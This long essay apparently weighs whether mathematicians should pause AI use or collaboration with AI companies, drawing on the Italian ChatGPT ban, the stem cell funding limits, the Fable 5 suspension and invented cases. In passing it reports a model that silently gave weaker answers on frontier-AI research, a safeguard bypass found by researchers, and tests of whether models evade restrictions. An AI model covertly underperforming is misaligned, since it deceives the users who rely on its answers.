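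Whether anyone could check a pause depends on what has stopped. A very large training run needs so many specialised chips that they are hard to hide. Research on better methods is harder to detect. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed no more computing than eight high-end chips provide, an amount he considers effectively undetectable. He still lists 28 ways to check compliance, from rewards for whistleblowers to full-time inspectors like those the United States has kept at every nuclear power plant since 1978, though some aren't ready to use. AI systems may also soon do most of the research, and they are easier than people to copy and hide.

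AGMAI's request falls between these two cases. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is running thousands of agents on an open problem or serving its customers, because both happen in the same data centres. The group would probably learn of a breach only when the company published a proof, and the company could avoid that by withholding the proof until it had released the model. But a company gives up much less by leaving the open problems alone for a few months than by halting its next model. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access much like an employee's. Such an evaluator could confirm whether the tests had stopped, if AGMAI asked for this and the company agreed.

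## What stopping costs researchers and their fields

Anthropic's executives could weigh a six-week delay against the few months that separate them from their rivals. The number theorist has no similar way to judge what she would lose by giving up ChatGPT until next summer. The closest evidence comes from interruptions that governments imposed. Italy blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023, the United States limited federal money for stem cell research for more than seven years, and a US order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models in June 2026. The people affected had little or no warning, so unlike someone who pauses by choice, they couldn't finish a paper first or prepare their co-authors.

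### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, used the ban as a natural experiment. They used GitHub's public records to compare the daily activity of programmers in Italy, who had suddenly lost ChatGPT, with that of programmers in nearby countries, who still had it.

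In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 professional users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days and then recovered.

For that result, they counted only releases as output, meaning finished versions of a program that other people can download. On an average day, about 2.4 per cent of the developers who listed an employer or other organisation made a release, and the ban lowered this share by about 1.2 percentage points. The same developers' total activity and the amount of code they submitted showed no statistically significant change. Developers who listed no organisation showed no systematic effect.

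Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the lost time probably went into getting around the ban. They compared Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries that had behaved like it before the ban. After the ban, Italians searched more for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and used Tor, a program for anonymous browsing, more.

A year later the economists replaced this study with a larger one and reached a different conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days before the ban and four after it. They found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, though these developers did slightly less of the routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers did more without ChatGPT.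 For two business days they were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on a given day, and the quality of their work also rose, but the effect then shrank.

A likely explanation is that ChatGPT was wasting beginners' time. The economists cite a test in which it answered 52 per cent of 517 programming questions incorrectly, and readers missed the errors 39 per cent of the time. An experienced programmer would have spotted more of them.

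Anyone who cites the Italian ban as proof that losing AI halves productivity is therefore relying on a superseded result. The newer result shouldn't reassure the number theorist much either, because it covers four days of programming with a chatbot from early 2023, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. The models she uses now are far better at mathematics than that chatbot was at code, so she presumably has more to lose. The evidence on circumvention may still apply more than the productivity evidence does, although it is tentative in the later study. People who lose a tool without agreeing to it will probably look for a way to get it back, which is a problem for a department that talks its members into a pause they don't believe in.

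### The limits on stem cell funding

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, because scientists destroy embryos to obtain them. Researchers could get no federal money for work on cells extracted after that date, and only limited money for work on some of the older ones (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*). The policy lasted until 9 March 2009. It did not ban the research, so anyone with other funding could continue.

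In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), the best-known attempt to measure the damage, Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated how much American scientists would have published without the policy. A simple count of American papers would have been misleading because the field was new and growing everywhere. They tracked citations to early papers in the field, in the United States and abroad, and compared them with citations in research that the policy didn't affect. American work fell 35 to 40 per cent short of the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then recovered.

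The recovery was uneven, led by scientists at elite universities and those with partners abroad. This makes sense because an elite university could find private donors and build a separate laboratory for work the government wouldn't fund, and a foreign partner could do the restricted part of a joint project.

Other researchers have questioned how large the loss was. Vakili and colleagues concluded that, after a brief lag, American stem cell research kept pace with related fields. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* describes scientists as divided over whether the policy made the United States fall behind. These accounts are largely compatible if the loss was real but came early. They differ more over how to estimate what would have happened without the policy, which nobody could observe.

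Totals also don't show what it was like to work under the policy. *Stem Cell Promise, Interrupted*, a 2007 report, covers the states and private donors who stepped in. It also describes a scientist named Ware, who expected the federally approved cells to become "historical lines" because better techniques had already made them seem outdated. A mathematician who agrees to avoid only the newest models could have a similar experience, because an older model might serve her well for six months but be a serious handicap after three years.

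The stem cell policy is only a loose comparison for AI, because it withheld money but left the methods available, and it lasted much longer than any pause the number theorist is likely to agree to. But it suggests that a field can recover even when some of its researchers don't. A doctoral student who changed subject in 2002 wouldn't have got those years back when American output recovered.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

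Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later because of a US government order that it could not decline. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, which only selected partners could use. *Grounded*, a newsletter article on the episode, reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the order.

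Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after nearly three weeks offline.

The government was concerned about a way researchers at Amazon had found to get round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method made the model identify some software vulnerabilities that less capable models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it also trained a new filter that blocks the method in more than 99 per cent of cases.

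Security researchers objected the most. Stan (*100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, 2026) reported that about 100 of them had called on the government to reverse the ban. They argued that it took a tool away from people who defend computer systems while a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, filled the gap with its own model. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) described a broader worry that the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research. Such rules could do more damage than a short suspension, because researchers who don't know what is allowed may avoid work that nobody has forbidden.

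The letter appeared on the third day of the suspension, so the harm it described was a prediction, with no count of attacks that defenders had failed to stop. Most scientists probably lost little. The model had been public for only three days, hardly long enough for anyone to build a project around it, and Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, still worked. The same order a year after release would have interrupted many more experiments.

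Some of the angriest complaints about Fable 5 came before the order and concerned Anthropic's own limits on the model. The company had disclosed, on page 13 of a 319-page document, that the model would give weaker answers without telling the user if it detected work on building frontier language models. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called this "appalling" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Within two days Anthropic apologised and promised to tell users whenever it applied the limit, but it kept the limit. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert argued that academics should have access without such safeguards. His post includes a complaint from a researcher who builds language models of genomes and wouldn't even try Fable 5 because of its filters.

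The model was hardly more useful to that researcher before the suspension than during it. The episode also did lasting harm, because the new filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Any estimate of what scientists lost in June therefore has to separate the effects of the government's order, which lasted 19 days, from those of the company's restrictions, which had no end date.

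### Who pays most

If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, the order would have applied only to foreigners. An American professor could have kept using Fable 5 while her Indian doctoral student, in the same office and on the same project, could not. Voluntary pauses also hurt some people much more than others, though they don't discriminate by nationality.

How much a pause harms a researcher probably depends most on the length of their contract. A six-month pause takes up a quarter of a two-year postdoctoral post, but only a fortieth of the 20 years a professor may have left before retirement. Foreign students can be under even more pressure. *Policy changes for international students threaten U.S. competitiveness* (Powell, 2026) describes a four-year limit for foreign doctoral students in the United States, where a doctorate takes six years on average. A student facing that limit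 can't simply add the lost time at the end.

A researcher who gives up a tool for six months loses less than six months of work if she can carry on without it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a number theorist can do in four days with ChatGPT what takes her five days without it. In 26 weeks without the tool, she would do four-fifths as much work and end up about five weeks behind. A computer scientist whose thesis is about how a frontier model behaves would lose nearly all of the 26 weeks if she agreed to stop testing it. The US gain-of-function pause likewise halted some projects outright, and it lasted longer than many postdoctoral contracts.

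In the Italian study, the less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT, at least for a few days, so junior people may not always lose the most. A student who has been accepting a model's wrong answers might also do better work without it. But she still has the most to lose if she stops using it just before applying for jobs and her work gets worse.

Stopping can make work for co-authors who didn't choose to stop. If one of three authors stops using AI, the other two can carry on, but they may have to do the literature searches and computer checks that she used to do with a model. AHM's required pledge not to publish AI-generated text also restricts what co-authors can contribute. A member who wants to keep the pledge can't put her name to a joint paper whose introduction Claude wrote, so somebody has to rewrite the introduction, even if the other authors were happy with it. This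 is a small job in most papers, but it would be a large one for a group that had relied on a model to draft hundreds of pages of technical argument.

A pause could hurt groups with little money either more or less than rich ones. A well-funded professor who gives up AI can hire a programmer or a specialist in Lean for some of the same work, whereas a mathematician at a small college may have only a cheap AI subscription. The recovery of stem cell research suggests that rich institutions find substitutes sooner. But poorer groups also have less AI to give up, because they could never afford its most expensive uses. If everyone paused together, the gap between poorer and richer groups might narrow for a while.

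A boycott can also cost researchers funding. NDTV reports that OpenAI is partly funding the Simons Foundation's programme, which will support basic science as well as mathematics. A researcher who has stopped working with OpenAI would have to decide whether to apply for a workshop grant from it. She could reasonably say that she is dealing with the foundation and not the company, since the foundation makes the awards. A stricter colleague would turn the money down, which is easier for someone who already has a grant.

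### The cost of carrying on

People who have pledged to avoid AI would object that this section considers only the harm done by stopping. They think mathematicians who keep using AI are losing skills and young people are losing careers.

Some experimental evidence about skills comes from *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics exercises. Students who had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48 per cent better in practice than students with only their notes and textbook. In a later exam without the chatbot, they did 17 per cent worse than the students who had never had it. A version designed to give hints rather than answers avoided most of this harm.

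Experts may lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in about 28 per cent of patients before the clinics adopted it and about 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

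Neither study is about research mathematicians, and proving a theorem is very different from doing a school exercise or reading a medical scan. But both make the worry about lost skill plausible, and they suggest that how people use the tool matters as much as whether they use it. The number theorist might protect most of her skill by working on each lemma alone for a few days before showing it to ChatGPT. For a first-year student who has never proved anything difficult without help, a complete six-month break could be well worth the delay.

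The evidence on careers is weaker. Hao and colleagues found fewer junior scientists on papers that used AI, but this was a correlation, and it came from other fields. The fear is also about what universities and companies will do, and the number theorist's pause would not create any posts. It might hurt a student's chances if hiring committees count papers and the other candidates have kept using AI. A department could do more for its students by agreeing to keep giving them suitable problems and to judge them on work they can explain.

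A researcher can be overtaken by a machine whether or not she pauses her own work with AI. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction. Mathematicians had already proved it in up to three dimensions, and Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI's proof extends it to any number. Someone working on the four-dimensional case would have lost the race even with ChatGPT's help, because OpenAI has more powerful tools than it sells. She should therefore not count that loss against a pause.

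### Divisions and secrecy among mathematicians

The dispute has also made it harder for mathematicians to trust one another. AHM's pledges contribute slightly, because the association publishes its members' names. Colleagues may wonder why someone hasn't joined, although she may dislike public pledges or never have heard of AHM. Suspicions about money are more serious.

Sam Raskin's complaint about undisclosed payments remains an allegation, and nobody outside the companies knows how common such payments are. But in at least one documented case, an AI company's funding went undisclosed. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* describes how Epoch AI, a research organisation, had more than 60 mathematicians write problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark introduced in November 2024. OpenAI funded the benchmark under an agreement that barred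 Epoch from saying so until OpenAI announced its model o3 on 20 December.

OpenAI then used the benchmark in its marketing. It reported that o3 had solved 25.2 per cent of the problems, while earlier models had solved no more than 2 per cent. The company had access to many of the problems and solutions beforehand. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on them, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set private. According to a post that The Decoder cites, the mathematicians didn't know who was funding their work. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that the organisation should have pushed harder to be able to tell them.

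This case supports Raskin's general worry about disclosure but not his specific charge, because here the mathematicians were the ones who were not informed. It also shows that secrecy can discourage researchers from taking part in later projects, regardless of anyone's honesty. After FrontierMath, a mathematician invited to write problems for an independent group has good reason to ask who is paying, and may decide it is simpler to refuse.

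A conference on AI for physics, held in October 2026 at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in California, raised similar questions. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University and often criticises developments in physics, wrote about it in *OpenAI Conference at KITP*. In a recorded introduction, Nathaniel Craig, one of the six organisers, said that all six now worked for OpenAI, one as an employee and five as visiting scientists, but that the conference was "not an OpenAI program". Woit could find no other public mention of the connection. The published schedule also shows that the organisers did not record the sessions on how physicists and AI companies deal with each other.

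These facts are easy to check, but other parts of Woit's account are inference or rumour. He thinks it very likely that the organisers are well paid, based on reported OpenAI salaries of more than $1 million a year, but we can infer little from those about what a visiting scientist earns. OpenAI announced the Yang–Mills proof on the Monday after the conference ended, and Woit presumes that the organisers already knew about it and kept quiet for publicity.

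In a later post, *Getting Access*, Woit reports hearing that the schedule listed some panels as "academics only" because many participants worried about discussing ideas in front of people connected to the AI companies. They feared those people would take the ideas and develop them with models and computing that the academics couldn't use. He had also heard that a small group of American theorists was secretly arranging preferred access for itself, with a long-term plan to include many more people. He doesn't name his sources for either story.

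If the first story is right, it gives tasmin's argument about hiding unfinished ideas some of the evidence it lacked. Physicists apparently hid their unfinished ideas at a conference held to discuss them. But the story is a second-hand report about one meeting in another field.

The companies' secrecy makes matters worse. When leading mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, many complained that AI companies were withholding details of new results and breaking promises to be more open. According to Hindustan Times, they believe this makes needless errors more likely and could create an illusion of progress. As of that week, OpenAI had released the model's output for the Kakeya conjecture and for a result in computer science but withheld the Yang–Mills proof.

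Mathematicians learn less from each other when they stop talking freely, even if no one steals their ideas. A student often learns from a half-formed remark at a seminar that a problem is worth trying or that an approach has already failed. An academic with early access to a company's internal model may have made promises to the company that prevent him from making such remarks, and his colleagues may not want to make them to him. Giving up his access could slowly restore their trust. A subscriber who gives up ChatGPT regains much less trust, because her colleagues had little reason to fear that she would pass their ideas to OpenAI unless she was typing them into the chatbot.

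## Choosing a response and carrying it out

The number theorist doesn't have to choose between obeying AHM's appeal and ignoring it. From least to most restrictive, she could:

1. decline and give reasons;
2. continue, and disclose how she uses AI;
3. stop one activity, such as testing open problems on internal models;
4. join a conditional pledge;
5. stop a defined kind of work for a fixed time;
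6. abstain for good.

She can also answer differently for different parts of her work, which helps when a request passes the proportionality test for some activities but not others.

### Which findings lead to which answer

Declining a request to pause makes sense when the reasons given for it are false, or when stopping would make the harm worse, as it would for someone who explains machine-written proofs. If the researcher explains why she is declining, the requester can correct a mistake or narrow the request. There seems to be no signed public refusal of AHM's October appeal, and the closest statements to one came before it. On 10 September, Baker (2026) wrote in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that AI was "a fantastic tool" for him at this stage in his career, and that he had used it to prove theorems and create software. He thinks the debate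 over whether AI is good or bad misses the point, because the world isn't going back. That is a fair reply to someone who wants mathematicians to give up AI, but it gives AHM no reason why he should or shouldn't keep dealing with OpenAI.

Martin Hairer's reasons for joining AGMAI would make a better reply. Hairer argued that mathematicians who refuse to tell OpenAI how to publish properly can hardly complain when it publishes badly, and he called refusing on principle to talk to the companies an "ostrich" approach. Jerome Buzzi doubted that advice would help and wanted mathematicians to focus on organising themselves. Each may be right about different people, because nine eminent mathematicians can get a company's attention but most of their colleagues can't.

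Some experts have in effect declined AHM's appeal by helping OpenAI. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published 19 days after the appeal, describes asking outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand its latest results. A shepherd could argue to AHM that this work serves human understanding. That defence is weaker for the five physicists who are holding back the Yang–Mills proof until they are convinced by it. AGMAI has called for the details to be released immediately, as Peter Woit noted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. An academic invited to help could agree on the condition that everyone else can read the proof too.

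Continuing with disclosure suits someone who accepts some of the reasons but adds very little to the harm. It is probably best for the number theorist. She would keep using ChatGPT, opt out of having her chats used for training, name the tool in her papers and publish no argument she can't explain. Disclosure can be brief. When Terence Tao posted the Association for Human Mathematics' appeal on his blog, he added a one-sentence note that AI had converted it from another file format.

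If the request identifies one activity that causes most of the harm, the researcher can stop that activity and continue the rest. People who support such a stop don't necessarily want less AI. Matteo Capucci (2026) welcomed AGMAI's advice the day after it appeared. He liked its opening invitation to the companies not to do this work at all, and its remark that the companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models.

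A conditional pledge suits someone who is convinced but doesn't want to stop alone, as long as colleagues might join and someone counts the pledges. The proposal for laboratory employees, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, suggests that a pledge could be useful even if it never took effect, because the count would show how many people were ready to make a personal sacrifice. A low count could also hurt the cause, since a company could cite it as proof that its staff are content.

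Stopping for a fixed time is a better choice when the researcher expects to learn something by a certain date, such as whether a company will release its model. None of the autumn's appeals to mathematicians gave a date, so she would have to choose one. If many people stopped for the same month, the company would probably notice about as much as if they stopped indefinitely, and they would give up far less.

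Permanent abstention fits an objection that no realistic concession would remove, such as a belief that AI has no place in mathematics. Tasmin Chu, who blogs as tasmin, came close to this in an August post asking mathematicians not to collaborate with AI companies "for the foreseeable future". siliconreckoner lists her advice as refusing jobs, gifts and partnerships from the companies, and using language models judiciously or not at all. A mathematician could therefore follow her advice by permanently refusing the companies' money while still using their public models with care.

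### A doctoral student seven months from submission

The first invented case is a doctoral student in mathematics who reads AHM's appeal seven months before her thesis is due. She works out her proofs herself, but uses the public version of ChatGPT to find papers and to write code that computes examples. Her funding ends on the submission date. Her supervisor belongs to AHM but has never mentioned the appeal to her.

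As with the number theorist, the expected effect of leaving OpenAI is close to zero. The harm to her is easier to estimate. Suppose code and literature take up half of her remaining 30 weeks, and this work takes 25% longer without the model. Those 15 weeks would become almost 19, so she would submit nearly four weeks late and wouldn't be paid for the extra time.

She decides to keep using ChatGPT and to describe that use in her thesis. She tests the code on small examples worked out by hand and reads every paper before citing it. This agrees with the advice that Pavel Etingof (2026), a mathematician at MIT, wrote for students. His main principle is to "keep abreast of the math in anything you discuss with AI".

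She also keeps the thesis's main unpublished idea out of the chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that Tristan Buckmaster described early-career mathematicians who feared they had inadvertently contributed to OpenAI's results by using AI tools. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the precaution takes only a minute, and losing the idea could mean losing the thesis.

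Several changes would reverse her decision:

- If her university banned AI from theses, she would have to stop whatever she thought of AHM.
- If a theorem in the thesis depended on code that she couldn't explain, she should stop using the model for that part and write the code again herself.
- If a model that her university runs on its own computers did the job as well, she could leave OpenAI at almost no cost. According to Infobae, Hairer dismissed open-source models as an alternative because they can't compete with the most advanced ones, but he was talking about research mathematics. She could try one on her code for a week.
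- If she were in her first year, a six-month break might do her good.

### A professor with early access to an internal model

The professor in the second case sends about ten open problems a month to an unreleased OpenAI model and comments on its answers. He is one of 20 outside testers, is unpaid, and has signed a confidentiality agreement. AGMAI's request isn't addressed to him, but he agrees with it.

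He thinks OpenAI could replace most of what he does. If the rumour in *Getting Access* about theorists arranging preferred access is true, the company could find new testers quickly, at least in physics. His pause would therefore matter mainly as pressure on OpenAI's policy, especially if other testers joined him.

He also needs a condition that OpenAI hasn't already met. Asking for a count of the problems attempted would have been a good choice in September, but OpenAI has since published one. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI also published estimates of the computing used and summaries of some of the reasoning, but left out the prompts and the model's name, both of which AGMAI had asked for.

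The professor decides to stop submitting open problems for three months. He will resume sooner if OpenAI releases the model, or if it publishes the prompts and explains how it chose the problems. He also sets an end date because he can't count on negotiations. According to Infobae, the mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in October didn't agree on a joint statement or a date for new talks with the companies.

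He keeps his login so he can recheck earlier results and report dangerous behaviour, but asks OpenAI not to use his name in publicity during the pause. Before announcing anything, he asks the company and his university's lawyers what the agreement lets him disclose. If it bars him from mentioning the pause, the pause will influence nobody outside the company, and he might do better to return the login. He also writes to the other testers he knows, offering to extend his pause to six months if five of them join.

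If his work was to look for unsafe behaviour, he should carry on. He could also resume if OpenAI let an independent board decide who gets access. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, compared the situation with CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where a research board advised by scientific committees allocates access. Bridson asked why companies should decide who gets access in mathematics.

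If no other tester has joined after three months and OpenAI has simply replaced him, he has little reason to extend the pause as a means of pressure. If he still doesn't want to take part, he should give up his access and call it an abstention.

### An employee who runs the tests

The employee in the third case works for an AI company, where she tests an internal model on several hundred open problems a week. A mathematical society has asked the company to end these tests. She thinks the society is right, but about a fifth of the tests also record whether the model tries to get round its restrictions, and the company's safety team relies on that data. Two colleagues could take over her scripts within a day. She has enough savings to live on for four months, and her work visa depends on her job.

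If she walked out, the tests would continue the next morning. But unlike the professor, she knows who can stop the runs and can reach that person, so she starts with an internal objection. In a one-page memo, she quotes the society, asks who decided to carry on and why, and requests a written answer within 30 days. She also suggests keeping the safety runs but replacing the open problems with ones that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, if they agree to supply them.

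She can make an engineering argument as well as an ethical one. In *Slopocalypse*, Woit asked what OpenAI had gained by trying 4,000 open problems at once. A company trying to improve its product, he argued, would try far fewer and use the results to do better next time. Her manager may find this more persuasive than the society's reasons. The memo will also carry more weight if her two colleagues sign it, because the company couldn't then give the scripts to one of them.

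If the company refuses, she asks for reassignment to the safety runs. A transfer her manager approves is much less risky than refusing to run the tests, but it ends only her own part in the testing. She should hand over working scripts, since sabotaging them would damage the safety data and could get her fired.

She would resign only over something worse than a rejected memo. If the company told the society that the tests had stopped while instructing her to run them, she would have to leave or take part in a deception. She would also have good reason to leave if the company punished her for objecting. Resigning can attract attention. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that a researcher quit Anthropic over safety concerns on the day OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, and that within hours fears about AI had overshadowed the proof. But she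 can resign only once, and the press may not care about a dispute over mathematics problems.

She should get legal advice before sending the memo, and certainly before talking to anyone outside. In October, thezvi's *AI #192* linked to coverage of OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers. Companies dismiss people for many reasons, so the firings alone don't show that objecting is dangerous, but with her visa at stake, she shouldn't assume it is safe.

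If all the tests turned out to be part of the safety checks before release, she should instead keep running them and explain to her manager why the society should be told. If the company released the model, the society's objection would mostly disappear. If she became a permanent resident, she would lose less by resigning, but her resignation still wouldn't stop the tests.

### What to put in writing

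People who pause their work should write down the terms before the pause begins, since they may later remember the promise differently from the people who heard it. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *The Socratic PAUSE*, suggest a record for researchers deciding whether to rely on AI output, and it is easy to adapt. Their minimal record includes the claim, its intended use, the checks performed, anything unresolved, and the decision with a brief reason. If the researcher defers the decision, she also records what remains to be checked and when, or under what conditions, she will return to the decision.

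A written pause needs similar information:

- **Scope.** Name the activity and the models, in words that a colleague could apply without asking. "Unsolved problems on unreleased models" is clearer than "work with AI".
- **Start.** Leave enough time to warn co-authors and finish anything that would be unsafe or wasteful to abandon.
- **End condition.** Choose something that other people can observe, and add a date on which the pause will end anyway.
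- **Review date.** Set it about halfway through, so that there is time to notice harm or to learn that the request has changed.
- **Exceptions.** Safety work should usually continue. A hospital team should keep a tool in use for current patients until clinicians have a safe replacement. Students should decide for themselves, and a supervisor's pause shouldn't remove a tool that their thesis depends on.
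- **Who decides.** Name the person who will judge whether the condition has been met. It helps if that person gains nothing from either answer.
- **What is published.** This should include the terms, any ties to the company, any changes and the date of resumption.

The professor could adapt this text:

> From 4 January 2027, I will not submit unsolved mathematical problems to unreleased OpenAI models, or ask anyone else to submit them for me, because I agree with AGMAI that companies should not test such problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The pause will end when OpenAI releases the model I have been testing, or when it publishes its prompts and explains how it chose its test problems. Otherwise, it will end on 5 April 2027 unless I announce an extension and my reasons. I will review the pause on 15 February. A colleague with no ties to an AI company will judge whether OpenAI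 has met either condition. I will continue to check and explain existing results and to report unsafe behaviour. My students will make their own decisions. OpenAI gives me access to its models but does not pay me. I will publish any change to these terms and the date I resume.

The exception for existing results is there because stopping tests is different from hiding what they have already produced.

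### How responses go wrong

A pause with no end condition may look fine for months, until two participants give different answers about what would let them resume, or one of them wants to start again and can't explain what has changed. A researcher who realizes during the pause that the condition is missing can still add one, as long as she tells the people who heard the original promise.

Silent resumption is harder to spot. One sign is a published pause with no published end. Another is a new paper whose acknowledgements credit a company with providing access during months when the author had supposedly stopped. But to show that somebody broke a pause, critics need to know when the tests ran, because the date of an announcement can mislead. OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills result on 26 October, nearly a month after AGMAI's request, which could easily look like defiance. By the company's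 own account, the model had produced the proof on 9 September and a related one on 18 September.

Sometimes one person pauses and someone else continues the work. If the professor's postdoc starts sending ten problems a month from her own account, the group's total stays the same, so the pause has achieved nothing and she now carries the responsibility. To detect this, he should count problems for the whole group. The employee can make the same check after her transfer by asking how many open problems the company still runs.

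Senior researchers can pressure juniors to sign a pledge without meaning to. A department should worry if every student signs on the same day as the supervisor, or if nobody junior ever declines. Researchers can also face pressure to use AI. The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* quotes the Leiden drafters' concern that incentives to use AI could disrupt hiring and leave out researchers who are unwilling to use technologies controlled by organisations whose values they don't share. AHM, which has made hiring practices one of its three central working-group topics, could help both people who pledge and people who don't by recommending that hiring committees don't ask applicants whether they have taken a pledge.

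Finally, people refuse requests that nobody made. A mathematician who tells the Fields medallists that he won't give up AI has misread them, since Mint quotes their view that AI "offers the potential of enhancing and accelerating genuine mathematical study". Praise for AI's results can also fail to address the request. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a human who had proved OpenAI's October result on the Riemann hypothesis would get an instant Fields Medal. He wasn't answering AGMAI, and anyone who quotes him as if he were confuses the quality of a proof with who should have been able to look for it. The usual sign of this mistake is a reply that never quotes the request.

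OpenAI's reply to AGMAI was incomplete rather than mistaken, because it addressed only the advice on how to release results. Woit complained that AGMAI then declined to judge the release, writing that it was "ultimately up to the mathematical community" to assess how well OpenAI had followed its recommendations. The nine people who had written the recommendations a week earlier were better placed to make that assessment than the wider community. They could have republished the list with each item marked as met, partly met or ignored, beginning with the request to stop.
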